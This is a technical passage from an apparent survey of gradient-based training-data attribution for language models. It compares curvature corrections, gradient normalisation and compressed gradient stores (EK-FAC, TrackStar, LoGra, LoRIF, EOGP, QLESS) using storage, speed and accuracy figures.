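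After projection to 32 × 32, the limit falls to 16 tokens, so for almost any answer it is better to multiply the short vectors and keep the resulting 1,024 numbers. For each layer and operation, *dattri-LLM* estimates the arithmetic needed with the matrix and with its factors, then uses whichever needs less. The choice doesn't affect the scores. On Pythia 410M, with texts of 32 to 2,048 tokens, the automatic choice was never more than about 3% slower than the better fixed choice. Always forming the matrix took 16 to 50% longer for texts of up to 512 tokens, and always using the factors took 17% longer at 2,048 tokens.

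Summing over tokens saves space but prevents later analysis of individual tokens. This matters for the fact-tracing test of Yu and colleagues, where the large gains in recall came from counting only the highest-scoring tokens and using a loss that doesn't shrink the gradients of confidently predicted tokens. With both changes, even 16 × 16 features, taken at eight checkpoints, gave nearly perfect recall on invented functions, so the small dimension was not the main obstacle in that test. Storing each token's projected factors instead, with 32 numbers per side, would take 32,000 numbers per layer for a 500-token answer, about 31 times as many as the summed feature.

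Changing the loss needs no extra storage. It also helped on an existing fact-tracing benchmark, where the team removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. In the largest removal, taking out the documents TRAK chose lowered accuracy by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% with the original. Counting only the top ten tokens made a difference of at most six points on this benchmark, so changing the loss seems the better first step.

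*dattri-LLM* also reports an average throughput 3.2 times that of the fastest competing library in each setting. On four H200 GPUs, with 512-token texts and 64 × 64 features, it computed dot-product scores for 49.9 texts per second with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 24.6 for Bergson and 17.2 for LogIX. At 110 billion parameters, it processed 6.9 texts per second, enough to get through 6,000 texts in about 15 minutes. For EK-FAC at 7 billion parameters, *dattri-LLM* processed 83.9 texts per second, LogIX 24.2 and Bergson 0.5, but Bergson used full-size curvature matrices, so only the LogIX result is directly comparable.

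The advantage depends on the workload. On Pythia 410M, with equal batch sizes and a single A40 GPU, computing dot-product scores for 1,024 texts took about as long with *dattri-LLM* (41 seconds) as with Bergson (39 seconds), because running the model took most of the time. Skipping the ordinary weight gradients, which attribution on a finished model never uses, can also save time. Computing them made *dattri-LLM* runs 7 to 19% longer.

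## Correcting for curvature and gradient length

A plain dot product between gradients gives most weight to whatever makes them large, such as a style that every answer shares or the length of a text. A curvature correction reduces the influence of directions that many gradients share, and dividing each gradient by its length stops a few large ones from filling the top of the ranking.

### What the inverse Hessian does to a score

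Projection-based methods usually take the average of $g_ig_i^\top$ over the training examples as their curvature matrix. The curvature $\mu_j$ along a principal direction $u_j$ is then the mean square of the training gradients along that direction, and the corrected score is

$$\sum_j \frac{(q\cdot u_j)(g_i\cdot u_j)}{\mu_j+\lambda}$$

The dot product is the same sum without the division, so the correction discounts a match in proportion to how common it is.

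Suppose all the answers in a dataset of advice share a style. Their gradients are large along a style direction, with curvature 99, and mostly small along a second direction, with curvature 3. With damping $\lambda = 1$, the correction divides matches along the style direction by 100 and matches along the second by 4. The query gradient is $(10, 4)$. The last column of the table gives the cosine after dividing each gradient's coordinates by the square roots of these divisors, 10 and 2.

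| Example | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Corrected score | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, typical style | (10, 0) | 100 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| B, unusual content | (2, 6) | 44 | 0.65 | 6.2 | 0.92 |
| C, very long answer | (50, 6) | 524 | 0.97 | 11.0 | 0.84 |

The dot product and the plain cosine both rank A above B because A matches the query's style. Correcting for curvature alone puts B above A but leaves C first. B ranks first only with corrections for both curvature and gradient length.

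### Curvature from the stored features

The simplest feasible correction estimates curvature after projecting the gradients. LoGra does this separately for each layer, using the damped Gauss–Newton matrix of the projected gradients. If each side of a layer's gradient is projected to 64 numbers, the layer has 4,096 features and its curvature matrix takes 67 MB in single precision. But the matrix's size grows with the square of the feature count, and Li and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly 100,000 features per layer. A GPT-2 layer projected to 192 × 768 numbers would need 87 GB, unless the software keeps only the leading curvature directions, as LoRIF does.

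The usual damping rule, which Grosse and colleagues applied to each layer, sets $\lambda$ to a tenth of the layer's mean curvature. Random projection raises that mean because it roughly preserves the total curvature but spreads it over fewer coordinates. Projecting from 16.8 million coordinates to 4,096 makes $\lambda$ about 4,096 times as large, so two methods with the same nominal damping may apply corrections of very different strength.

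### EK-FAC

EK-FAC works on full gradients and uses the structure of a linear layer to avoid building the enormous curvature matrix. The calculation has four steps for each layer.

1. Run the model over a sample of the data, drawing the answer tokens from the model's own predictions. Average $aa^\top$ over the layer's inputs and $\delta\delta^\top$ over its output derivatives.
2. Find the eigenvectors $v_k$ of the input average and $u_j$ of the output average.
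3. Run over the data again and record the mean square of $u_j^\top G\,v_k$ for every pair of eigenvectors, where $G$ is an example's gradient matrix. Call this $\mu_{jk}$.
4. Express the query gradient in these eigenvectors, divide each entry by $\mu_{jk}+\lambda$, and convert it back. Its dot product with each training gradient is the influence score.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, this takes about 50 million stored numbers.

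An older method, K-FAC, skips the third step and multiplies the eigenvalues of the two averages, which is correct only if input size and derivative size are independent. Suppose the squared input along $v_k$ and the squared derivative along $u_j$ are each 4 for half the tokens and 0 for the rest. Both averages are 2, so K-FAC gets 4. The true value is 8 if the large inputs and large derivatives always fall on the same tokens, and 0 if they never do.

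Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured the error each simplification introduces, using small networks that classify 8 × 8 images of digits. More accurate curvature consistently gave better influence scores, and K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues accounted for most of the error. EK-FAC corrects those eigenvalues but keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and ignores interactions between layers.

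It is unclear how far this carries over to compressed gradients of language models. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue step in their GPT-2-type models, so they used K-FAC and saved a pass over the data.

On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Heo and colleagues found that two projected methods, LoGra and GraSS, generally agreed better with EK-FAC's rankings when they estimated curvature after projection than when they applied EK-FAC's curvature before it. This may be because the projected estimate accounts for correlations among the remaining coordinates, which a correction made before projection cannot do.

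### DataInf

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid matrix inversion altogether. The exact formula averages $g_ig_i^\top + \lambda I$ over the examples and then inverts the result. DataInf inverts each example's matrix and then averages the inverses. Each inverse has a simple closed form, known as the Sherman–Morrison formula:

$$\left(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right)$$

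With the sign convention used here, the score of example $k$ in one layer is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(q\cdot g_k - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(q\cdot g_i)(g_i\cdot g_k)}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right)$$

The corrected score is the dot product minus a term for what the example has in common with the rest of the data. One pass over the gradients builds a corrected query vector, and a second pass takes its dot product with each training gradient. The running time is proportional to the number of parameters, and the memory needed is about the size of one layer's gradient.

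Swapping the order weakens the correction considerably. The exact inverse discounts direction $j$ by the fraction $\mu_j/(\mu_j+\lambda)$, and these fractions add up to the effective dimension, which was 149 in the earlier example with 6,000 curved directions. DataInf's total discount is the average of $\lVert g_i\rVert^2/(\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2)$ over examples, which is less than 1. It can discount one direction by 90%, or ten directions by 9% each, but not ten directions by 90% each. In a layer whose gradients vary in many directions, DataInf is therefore close to a plain dot product.

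Kwon and colleagues' bound on DataInf's error also favours small adapters, since it grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. They tested adapters of rank 1, 2 and 4 on RoBERTa-large with four two-class language tasks. DataInf's scores correlated better with the exact damped scores than plain dot products did at every rank, but DataInf's correlation generally fell as the rank rose. Gradients in a two-class task may well vary mainly along one or two directions, but this is less likely for free-text advice, even with a rank-one adapter.

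### TrackStar

TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues built for pretraining data, combines several corrections. It turns each gradient $g$ into

$$R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and then scales the result to length 1. The score is the dot product of two such vectors.

$V$ is the optimiser's running estimate of each parameter's mean squared gradient. Dividing both gradients by $\sqrt V$ corrects for curvature separately for each parameter, and it reduces the weight of parameters with unusually large gradients before the projection $P$ mixes them with the others. $R$ is the curvature matrix of the projected gradients.

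Chang and colleagues found that the top results still tended to resemble the query template in wording. They therefore made $R$ a weighted average of two matrices, one from the training data and one from the queries, with 90% or 99% of the weight on the queries. This discounts whatever the queries have in common.

They measured each correction by its tail-patch score, given here in percentage points, on 5,415 factual queries to an 8-billion-parameter model. They ran one search over 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and another over the 365 million passages of C4, the model's pretraining corpus.

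| Corrections | Wikipedia sentences | C4 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | – |
| Optimiser | – | 0.04 |
| Unit length | 0.65 | – |
| Unit length, optimiser | 0.71 | 1.95 |
| Unit length, curvature | 0.85 | – |
| Unit length, optimiser, curvature | 0.87 | – |
| TrackStar (with mixed curvature) | 0.90 | 2.11 |

Scaling gradients to unit length made the largest difference in both searches. The optimiser term added little once the curvature matrix was included. Mixing in the queries mainly helped to find sentences that state the fact. It raised the share of facts with such a sentence in the top ten from 41% to 50%, but hardly changed the tail-patch score.

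Mixing looks risky for tracing misalignment. If the queries are all misaligned answers, they share misalignment as well as wording, and the correction would discount both. An investigator could instead estimate $R$ from the training data alone, or include matched aligned answers among the queries and use them for the mix.

### Why long gradients dominate

Chang and colleagues sum the loss over tokens, so a text's gradient is the sum of its token gradients. If the token gradients point in unrelated directions, the length of the sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and so does the size of its chance dot product with any query's gradient. A 2,000-token passage would then have chance scores ten times as large as a 20-token one. If the token gradients share a direction, the ratio rises towards 100. In a corpus of hundreds of millions of passages, long passages that match by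 chance can fill the top ten results. Chang and colleagues often retrieved long, irrelevant passages from C4 when they did not scale gradients to unit length.

Averaging the loss over tokens can cause the opposite problem. The unrelated parts of the token gradients cancel more in a long answer, so the shortest answers get the largest scores by chance.

Cosine similarity removes both effects, but it also discards real differences in how much examples matter. If two gradients point the same way and one is ten times as long, a training step on the longer one moves the model ten times as far, yet both get the same score. But a short gradient at the end of training may only mean that the model has already learned the example. In that case the dot product undervalues the example, and cosine similarity may be fairer.

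Scaling gradients to unit length can also make text fragments rank higher. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top-ten results for factual queries to their Wikipedia model were phrases without a finite verb, such as a city and a date. They attribute this to normalisation, because a single mention of the right name makes up most of the gradient of such a short text.

### Conflicting evidence on curvature

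In Li and colleagues' GPT-2 test, LoGra reached an LDS of 0.312 with its largest store. With the same storage, TrackStar reached 0.262 and projected dot products only 0.058. The gap between LoGra and dot products was much smaller on OLMo 3 7B, where LoGra had a tail-patch score of 0.546 and dot products 0.411 with about 1.6 TiB of storage.

Curvature correction can help less, or not at all, when the task is only to choose examples. Paulo and colleagues found cosine similarity almost as good as EK-FAC for filtering bad advice. Correction did worse when Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, chose data to add, selecting 5% of an instruction dataset for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over seven tasks, curvature-corrected influence scored 57.3, compared with 61.2 for LESS, which uses cosine similarity, and 63.0 for random selection.

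Part of the disagreement comes from what the tests measure. The LDS adds up scores, so it depends on their size as well as their order. Suppose 10,000 examples have exactly the right scores, with a standard deviation of 1, and another 100 irrelevant examples score 30 or −30 at random. The irrelevant scores account for 90% of the variance in the predicted sums, and the LDS falls from 1 to about 0.3 even if retraining adds no noise. But if an investigator removes the top-scoring fifth, only about 50 of the 2,020 examples are removed by mistake. Dot products could therefore have a very low LDS and still be useful for filtering.

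This doesn't fully explain the smaller gap on OLMo. Li and colleagues found that tail-patch scores rose almost linearly with the LDS across methods on GPT-2. A fivefold gap in one score could still be a smaller ratio in the other, because the line need not pass through zero. A coarser projection may also have lowered the corrected scores on OLMo, since it shortened each side of a layer 128-fold, compared with 8-fold for GPT-2. With less compression, LoRIF reached 0.986 on OLMo, but there is no dot-product result at that size, so it is unclear whether the gap would widen.

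Scaling to unit length explains another part of the difference between these results. Li and colleagues tested dot products with no length correction, whereas Paulo and colleagues started from cosines. In the Wikipedia search, unit length alone supplied more than half of TrackStar's total improvement over the dot product, so curvature has less to add when a comparison starts from cosines. Curvature still helped when Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all their scores to unit length. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method, while K-FAC was best at finding the grammatical constructions and TrackStar at finding the facts. Differences in text length can't explain the GPT-2 result, because every training sequence had 512 tokens, though gradient lengths can vary for other reasons.

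The way Paulo and colleagues built their query may also explain why EK-FAC added so little. Curvature correction helps by discounting directions that gradients share, but it has nothing to discount if the query gradient has no component along them. The signed weights in their query should cancel much of that component. Repeating the test with a query built from misaligned answers alone would check this.

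In data selection, the problem seems to be redundancy. Heo, Yun and colleagues kept the same curvature-corrected scores but penalised each candidate for overlapping with examples already chosen, and the average rose from 57.3 to 66.9. The corrected scores evidently contained useful information, but taking the top 5% by score alone selected too many near-duplicates. Cosine similarity is a reasonable starting point for filtering a fairly uniform dataset, and a curvature correction is worth testing on the same features. The correction matters more for predicting how much removing examples will change the model.

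### Accuracy lost before compression

The GPT-2 test in which Quirke and colleagues compared MAGIC with EK-FAC also covered SOURCE and TrackStar. The scores are averages over 50 queries.

| Method | What it follows | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The entire training run | 0.983 ± 0.005 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run | 0.387 ± 0.039 |
| EK-FAC | The final model, uncompressed gradients | 0.257 ± 0.015 |
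| TrackStar | The final model, 1,024 numbers per module | 0.184 ± 0.015 |

The step from EK-FAC to TrackStar loses 0.073, which includes the effects of scaling gradients to unit length and using a different curvature estimate, as well as compression. The step from MAGIC to EK-FAC loses 0.726. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) points to one cause, which is that a formula based on the final Hessian ignores the path of training, so retraining may not arrive at the parameters it predicts. SOURCE divides training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

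Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. MAGIC has to train the model itself and propagate each query back through the whole training run, and SOURCE needs saved checkpoints. A developer who controls a short fine-tuning run can use either method. With many queries, or only a finished model, EK-FAC and TrackStar are the realistic choices. Neither accounts for the training run, and a larger projection can't make up for that.

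These figures can't be combined with LDS values from other set-ups. LoGra's 0.312 in Li and colleagues' test is higher than EK-FAC's 0.257 in Bergson's, but when Li and colleagues ran both methods, EK-FAC scored higher, at 0.394. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on half of WikiText-103 at a time and averaged five models for each subset to reduce noise. Averaging alone can raise LDS substantially. If randomness in training contributes as much variance as the choice of subset, even perfect attribution scores reach a correlation of only about 0.7 with single models, but about 0.9 with averages of five.

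## Storing features once and reusing them for many queries

Every score described so far combines a gradient from the query with a gradient from a training example. In the influence score $q^\top H_\lambda^{-1} g_i$, $q$ is the query gradient, $g_i$ is the gradient of training example $i$, and $H_\lambda$ is the curvature matrix plus damping. Only $q$ depends on the query. The feature $H_\lambda^{-1} g_i$ depends on the model, the dataset and example $i$, so an investigator can compute it once for every training example and save the results as a gradient store. Each new query then needs only its own gradient and one dot product per example.

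TrackStar's mixed curvature matrix is an exception because Chang and colleagues estimate part of it from the queries. A reusable store for TrackStar should hold the projected gradients from before the matrix is applied, so that a new set of queries requires only a new matrix.

### What has to stay fixed

A stored gradient describes one checkpoint, so it no longer applies if the developer trains the model further or retrains it without some of the examples. *dattri-LLM* can reuse saved gradients across queries and attribution methods, but only if they meet each method's gradient and checkpoint requirements. LESS, for instance, needs features from four checkpoints, not just the final model, and converts each training gradient into an Adam step before projecting it.

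Saving gradients during fine-tuning seems to avoid the extra pass over the data. Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, can do this, increasing running time by an estimated 17%. But the model changes at every step, so gradients saved early and late in the run are computed at different parameter values. They therefore suit methods that follow the training run, but not the influence function, which requires all gradients to be computed at the same parameter values.

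The prompt template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, also has to stay the same. Changing it alters the activations at every later token, and therefore the gradient, even if the answer is identical.

The loss mask determines which tokens count towards the loss. Kim and colleagues restrict it to the answer, so that the gradient matches the update the example would contribute during instruction tuning. Without the mask, the store would include gradients from predicting the user's prompts, which the original training never applied. Truncating long examples also excludes tokens from the stored gradients. Li and colleagues kept the first 1,024 tokens of each example for one model and 512 for another, so later tokens could not affect a score.

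The query must go through the same projection matrices as the training data. With the wrong random seed, the scores are noise around zero, but the mistake is easy to miss because the software still returns a ranking. Recomputing the features of a few training examples with the query settings and comparing them with the stored copies would catch this mistake and most errors in the template or mask.

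Storing features before curvature correction and scaling to unit length lets the investigator later change the damping or switch from dot products to cosine similarity. Bergson can apply both steps before saving, which simplifies queries but limits the stored features to one kind of score.

### A store or a single pass

Bergson supports both approaches. Its build command saves the features, and its query command searches them for any later query. Its score command takes a list of queries, streams through the training examples and saves only their scores against those queries. Because it doesn't store the gradients, they need no lossy compression, but any new query requires another pass over the data.

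A single pass can handle many queries if their gradients fit in memory. Suppose an investigator wants a separate ranking for each of the 44 questions that Paulo and colleagues asked their misaligned models. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the 44 uncompressed query gradients would occupy 704 GB. Grosse and colleagues reduce each layer's query gradient to rank 32, which for 4,096 × 4,096 layers cuts the total to about 11 GB. The investigator doesn't need this compression if they combine all the answers into one query, as Paulo and colleagues did.

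A store is more useful when users make queries over time or when the result of one query prompts another. For large stores, Bergson can also build an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which finds the top few examples without scoring all the others. This helps with reading the ten most influential examples, but is less useful for removing a fifth of the data, which requires a score for nearly every example.

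### Reading becomes the bottleneck

With stored features, the investigator no longer has to recompute training gradients but does have to read the features. Li and colleagues timed LoGra on GPT-2 with 233,000 training texts, 1,000 queries and a 575 GiB store. Scoring took 211 seconds, and 96% of that was spent loading features, so a faster graphics processor would hardly have helped. The loading speed works out to about 3 GB per second. A batch of 487 queries took the same 211 seconds, so it is best to run several queries together.

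At that speed, the 5.9 GB of 32 × 32 features for 6,000 examples would load in about two seconds, so reading time is a minor problem for a small fine-tuning set. It matters for datasets with millions of examples, or with the larger projections that gave much better LDS values in the same GPT-2 experiments.

### LoRIF: two vectors in place of a matrix

LoRIF, the method of Li and colleagues, starts with LoGra's two-sided projection and compresses the result again. It approximates each layer's projected gradient $M$ by the product of two vectors:

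$$M \approx uv^\top$$

Approximating the $32 \times 32$ matrix $M$ as $uv^\top$ means storing 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The software finds $u$ and $v$ by power iteration, which multiplies a starting vector by $M$ and $M^\top$ in turn until it converges on the strongest direction. The dot product of two such features is $(u\cdot u')(v\cdot v')$, which can be computed without rebuilding the matrices. SimpleLoRIF, Reddy and colleagues' filter, uses the same 64 numbers but omits the curvature correction because it needs only a ranking.

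The approximation relies on the tokens of an answer having similar gradients, so that their sum is close to a single outer product. It is still rough. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, one pair of vectors captured 31% to 39% of the squared length of the projected gradients, depending on the type of layer. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, one pair captured 55% to 74%.

Unlike the noise from random projection, this error doesn't average out to zero. Suppose a projected gradient has a component of size 3 that reflects the answer's style and a component of size 2 that reflects its content, with the two perpendicular in both their row and column directions. LoRIF keeps the style component and discards the content component. A query that matches only the content then gets a score of zero from this layer, even if the investigator repeats the calculation many times.

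LoRIF can still reach a similar LDS to LoGra with less storage, because its store grows more slowly with the size of the projection. Doubling both sides of the projection quadruples the size of a full matrix but only doubles the size of the two vectors LoRIF stores instead. On GPT-2, shortening each side 4-fold and keeping the full matrices gave an LDS of 0.353 with a store of 2,298 GiB. Replacing the matrices with pairs of vectors cut the store to 16.6 GiB but sharply lowered the LDS, to 0.207. LoGra needed 144 GiB to reach 0.214.

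### Curvature without the full matrix

Larger projections also make the curvature matrix too large (87 GB for a GPT-2 layer at this size), so LoRIF keeps only its leading directions. It stacks the projected training gradients as rows of a matrix and uses a truncated singular value decomposition to find the $r$ directions $w_j$ along which the gradients are largest, with singular values $\sigma_j$. LoRIF treats the curvature as $\sigma_j^2$ along these directions and as zero everywhere else.

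The Woodbury identity gives the inverse of a matrix that differs from a simple one in only a few directions. Here the simple matrix is $\lambda I$, and the influence score becomes

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(q\cdot g_i - \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2+\lambda}\,(q\cdot w_j)(g_i\cdot w_j)\right)$$

where $q$ and $g_i$ are now projected gradients. Like DataInf's score, this is a dot product minus a correction, but it can discount each of the $r$ directions almost completely. Leaving out a direction with $\sigma_j^2$ far below $\lambda$ does little harm because its discount would be close to zero anyway. For the GPT-2 layer, 4,096 directions take 2.4 GB in single precision instead of 87 GB.

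The truncation also changes the damping. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ from the mean of the leading curvatures, whereas LoGra usually uses the mean of all of them. LoRIF's damping is therefore heavier, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of storage.

### What LoRIF gains

The table compares the two methods on GPT-2, OLMo 3 7B (2.2 million fine-tuning examples) and Apertus 70B (3.8 million). The score is the LDS for GPT-2 and the tail-patch score, in percentage points, for the others. Times are for 487 queries on GPT-2 and 1,000 on the larger models.

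| Model and method | Reduction per side | Store | Time per batch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, LoGra | 32-fold | 36 GiB | 16 s | 0.137 |
| GPT-2, LoRIF | 16-fold | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s | 0.139 |
| GPT-2, LoGra | 8-fold | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.312 |
| GPT-2, LoRIF with 32 pairs of vectors | 4-fold | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.343 |
| OLMo 3 7B, LoGra | 128-fold | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.546 |
| OLMo 3 7B, LoRIF | 128-fold | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.495 |
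| OLMo 3 7B, LoRIF | 16-fold | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.986 |
| Apertus 70B, LoGra | 512-fold | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 0.177 |
| Apertus 70B, LoRIF | 256-fold | 334 GiB | 223 s | 0.262 |
| Apertus 70B, LoRIF | 64-fold | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 0.391 |

On OLMo with the same projection, LoRIF uses a twentieth of LoGra's storage, and the small drop in the tail-patch score is within the margin of error. Making the projection eight times as large per side nearly doubles LoRIF's score, and its store is still 60% smaller than LoGra's. The pattern is similar on Apertus, but the two models' scores aren't comparable because Li and colleagues trained on the 8 top-ranked examples at once for OLMo and on 48 for Apertus, with a learning rate they tuned by hand for each model.

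The best GPT-2 setting keeps 32 pairs of vectors per layer, which makes its queries slower than LoGra's. Preparation also takes about six hours instead of 37 minutes.

LoRIF's higher LDS also makes little difference to which examples an investigator would remove. For each of 10 queries, Li and colleagues removed the top-ranked quarter of the GPT-2 training data and retrained the model. Perplexity on the query rose by 13.1 on average with LoRIF's ranking and by 12.7 with LoGra's. Part of both increases comes from training on less data for fewer steps.

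With 16.6 GiB of storage each, LoRIF also achieved a higher LDS than FactGraSS, 0.207 compared with 0.097. FactGraSS saves time on the projection but stores every resulting number.

The improvement on OLMo is visible in the top results. For a question about a group of matrices, LoGra's top training example was a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon password, while LoRIF's was a problem about matrix similarity. A language model judged 1,000 such results and rated 32% of LoGra's completely irrelevant, compared with 18% of LoRIF's. However, relevance doesn't guarantee influence. Searching by the similarity of the model's internal activations returned more relevant texts than LoGra did, but its tail-patch score was only 0.144.

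Li and colleagues also used the large set of OLMo queries to look for training examples that both methods ranked first for many queries but that the activation search never found. One was a request for a discriminatory monologue, presented as fiction from an alternate reality, with an answer that added a disclaimer and then complied. This example ranked first for queries about verbal abuse and legal negligence, among others. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned from such examples to add a disclaimer and comply. That is plausible, but neither method scales gradients to unit length, so an example with an unusually large gradient could also rank first for many unrelated queries. Repeating the search using cosine similarity would help to rule this out.

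### EOGP: features for unknown queries

Whoever builds a store doesn't yet know the queries, so Heo and colleagues designed eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection (EOGP) to keep the numbers that limit the error for any query of a given size.

Splitting the curvature correction evenly between the two gradients gives $\tilde q = H_\lambda^{-1/2}q$ and $\tilde g_i = H_\lambda^{-1/2}g_i$, and the influence score becomes the plain dot product $\tilde q\cdot\tilde g_i$. Suppose the store keeps only the part of $\tilde g_i$ that lies in some $k$-dimensional subspace, and let $\Pi$ be the projection onto it. The error in the score is then

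$$\tilde q\cdot(I-\Pi)\,\tilde g_i$$

Among queries with $\lVert\tilde q\rVert \le 1$, the worst one points straight along the discarded part $(I-\Pi)\tilde g_i$, and the error equals the length of that part. Averaging the squared error over the $n$ training examples gives the quantity to minimise:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert(I-\Pi)\,\tilde g_i\big\rVert^2$$

PCA without mean subtraction minimises this reconstruction error. Heo and colleagues prove that no other linear method using $k$ numbers per example can achieve a lower error.

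The guarantee is weaker than "worst case" suggests because it takes the worst query for each example but then averages over examples. It can therefore hold even when PCA drops a direction that only a few examples use. Suppose 99 corrected gradients are $(1, 0)$, one is $(0, 3)$, and there is room for one coordinate. Keeping the first coordinate gives an average squared error of 0.09, and keeping the second gives 0.99. PCA keeps the first, which removes the information needed to find the one example that matters for a query along the second direction.

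PCA on full gradients is impossible at this scale, so EOGP approximates it layer by layer.

1. Fit EK-FAC and keep the 262,144 directions with the highest curvature $\mu$. Divide the gradient's coordinate along each direction by $\sqrt{\mu+\lambda}$.
2. Compute these coordinates for a sample of 10,000 conversations and run PCA on them. Keep the leading $k$ directions, between 256 and 8,192 in the experiments. This step accounts for correlations that EK-FAC ignores.
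3. For each training example, save only the sign of each of the $k$ coordinates, along with their mean absolute size.
4. For a query, calculate the same $k$ coordinates but leave them at full precision. Add or subtract each one according to the stored sign, multiply the total by the stored size, and sum over the layers.

If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, storing only their signs and one shared magnitude preserves $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the squared length. Sixteen signs take up as much space as one half-precision number, so the same storage holds 16 times as many coordinates. On OLMo 2 7B, signs matched the EK-FAC ranking better than half-precision numbers did with the same storage, and almost as well as they did with the same number of coordinates.

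Storing only the sign of each coordinate, which takes one bit, distorts influence scores more for some kinds of feature than for others. On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues compared scores computed from signs with scores computed from half-precision numbers. The correlation was between 0.89 and 0.92 for EOGP, but for LoGra with random projectors it fell from 0.60 to 0.09 as the number of coordinates grew. Heo and colleagues suggest that EOGP's curvature correction makes the coordinates more equal in size, so discarding their sizes changes the scores less.

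### How well the compressed rankings hold up

Heo and colleagues compared EOGP with LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF on GPT-2, storing 12 to 1,536 KB per example instead of the 162 MB an uncompressed gradient takes up. EOGP had a higher LDS at 96 KB than any other method had at 1,536 KB, and at 384 KB it came close to the LDS of uncompressed K-FAC. Retraining without EOGP's top-ranked examples also raised perplexity more than retraining without those of the other methods. The comparison may be a little unfair to LoRIF, since Heo and colleagues gave it only 256 curvature directions, while Li and colleagues used at least 1,024 for GPT-2 on a larger dataset.

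Tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters measured each method's agreement with EK-FAC on 1,000 training examples and 100 queries. With less than 16 KB per example, EOGP remained competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. This comparison may favor EOGP because it uses EK-FAC's curvature. Heo and colleagues checked this by giving LoGra and GraSS the same correction before projection, and EOGP still did much better. On the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement was still improving at the largest budgets, so even EOGP's largest features lose some information there.

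### The matrices that all examples share

With 2,048 signs per layer, EOGP needs 256 bytes for the signs and 2 for their size. For the 448 weight matrices of OLMo 2 32B, that is 115.6 KB per example instead of 62.4 GB. But projecting a query also requires the shared PCA matrices, which take up 481 GB. The features for 6,000 examples take up 0.7 GB, so the matrices are almost 700 times as large.

LoGra with 32 × 32 features would need 918 KB per example for the same model, and EOGP needs 802 KB less. However, EOGP also has to store 481 GB of PCA matrices, so it saves space overall only above about 600,000 examples. For a smaller dataset, an investigator could reduce $k$ to 256, which cuts the matrices to 60 GB. EOGP-R, a variant that replaces PCA with a structured random projection, doesn't need these matrices but lacks PCA's guarantee.

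Building the store also takes 235 MB of temporary space per example for the coordinates from the first step, or 2.3 TB for the 10,000 conversations in the PCA sample. The PCA matrices slow down queries too. Scoring 100 queries against 1,000 stored examples took 60 seconds, including the time to load the matrices, so a single query could take almost as long.

### QLESS

QLESS, by Ananta and colleagues, applies the same low-precision idea to LESS. It divides the 8,192 numbers in each feature by the largest and rounds the results to 8, 4, 2 or 1 bits. At one bit, the features for 270,000 examples take up 1.03 GB instead of 16.5 GB. Training on the 5% of examples selected with these features gave an average score of 61.30 across five models and three benchmarks, compared with 61.33 for 16-bit features and 59.17 for random selection.

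Two-bit storage did worse than one-bit storage, averaging 60.31. It rounds each value to −1, 0 or 1, and any value whose magnitude is less than half the largest becomes 0. With 8,192 normally distributed values, about 95% would become 0. One-bit storage has no zero, so every coordinate keeps its sign.

The benchmark scores are a poor test of how well one-bit features preserve the rankings, because random selection does nearly as well. On Qwen 2.5 7B, one-bit selection scored 70.7 and random selection 70.4, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.5.

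### Bytes per example

The table uses the same 4,096 × 4,096 layer as before and the same model with 477 such layers. Its figures are based on two bytes per number, except for signs, and 256 curvature directions for LoRIF. The last column gives the largest matrix per layer that a curvature-corrected query needs in addition to the features. LESS and QLESS keep one vector for the whole model at each of four checkpoints, so their entries show one layer's share.

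| Scheme | Bytes per example, one layer | 477 layers, 6,000 examples | Largest shared matrix, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 33,554,432 | 96 TB | – |
| Exact token factors, 500 tokens | 8,192,000 | 23 TB | – |
| Adapter gradient, rank 32 | 524,288 | 1.5 TB | – |
| Adapter gradient, rank 1 | 16,384 | 47 GB | – |
| LoGra, 128 × 128 | 32,768 | 94 GB | 537 MB |
| LoGra, 32 × 32 | 2,048 | 5.9 GB | 2 MB |
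| LoRIF, 256 × 256, one pair of vectors | 1,024 | 2.9 GB | 34 MB |
| LoRIF, 32 × 32, one pair of vectors | 128 | 366 MB | 0.5 MB |
| EOGP, 2,048 signs | 258 | 738 MB | 1,074 MB |
| EOGP, 256 signs | 34 | 97 MB | 134 MB |
| LESS | 137 | 393 MB | – |
| QLESS, one bit | 9 | 25 MB | – |

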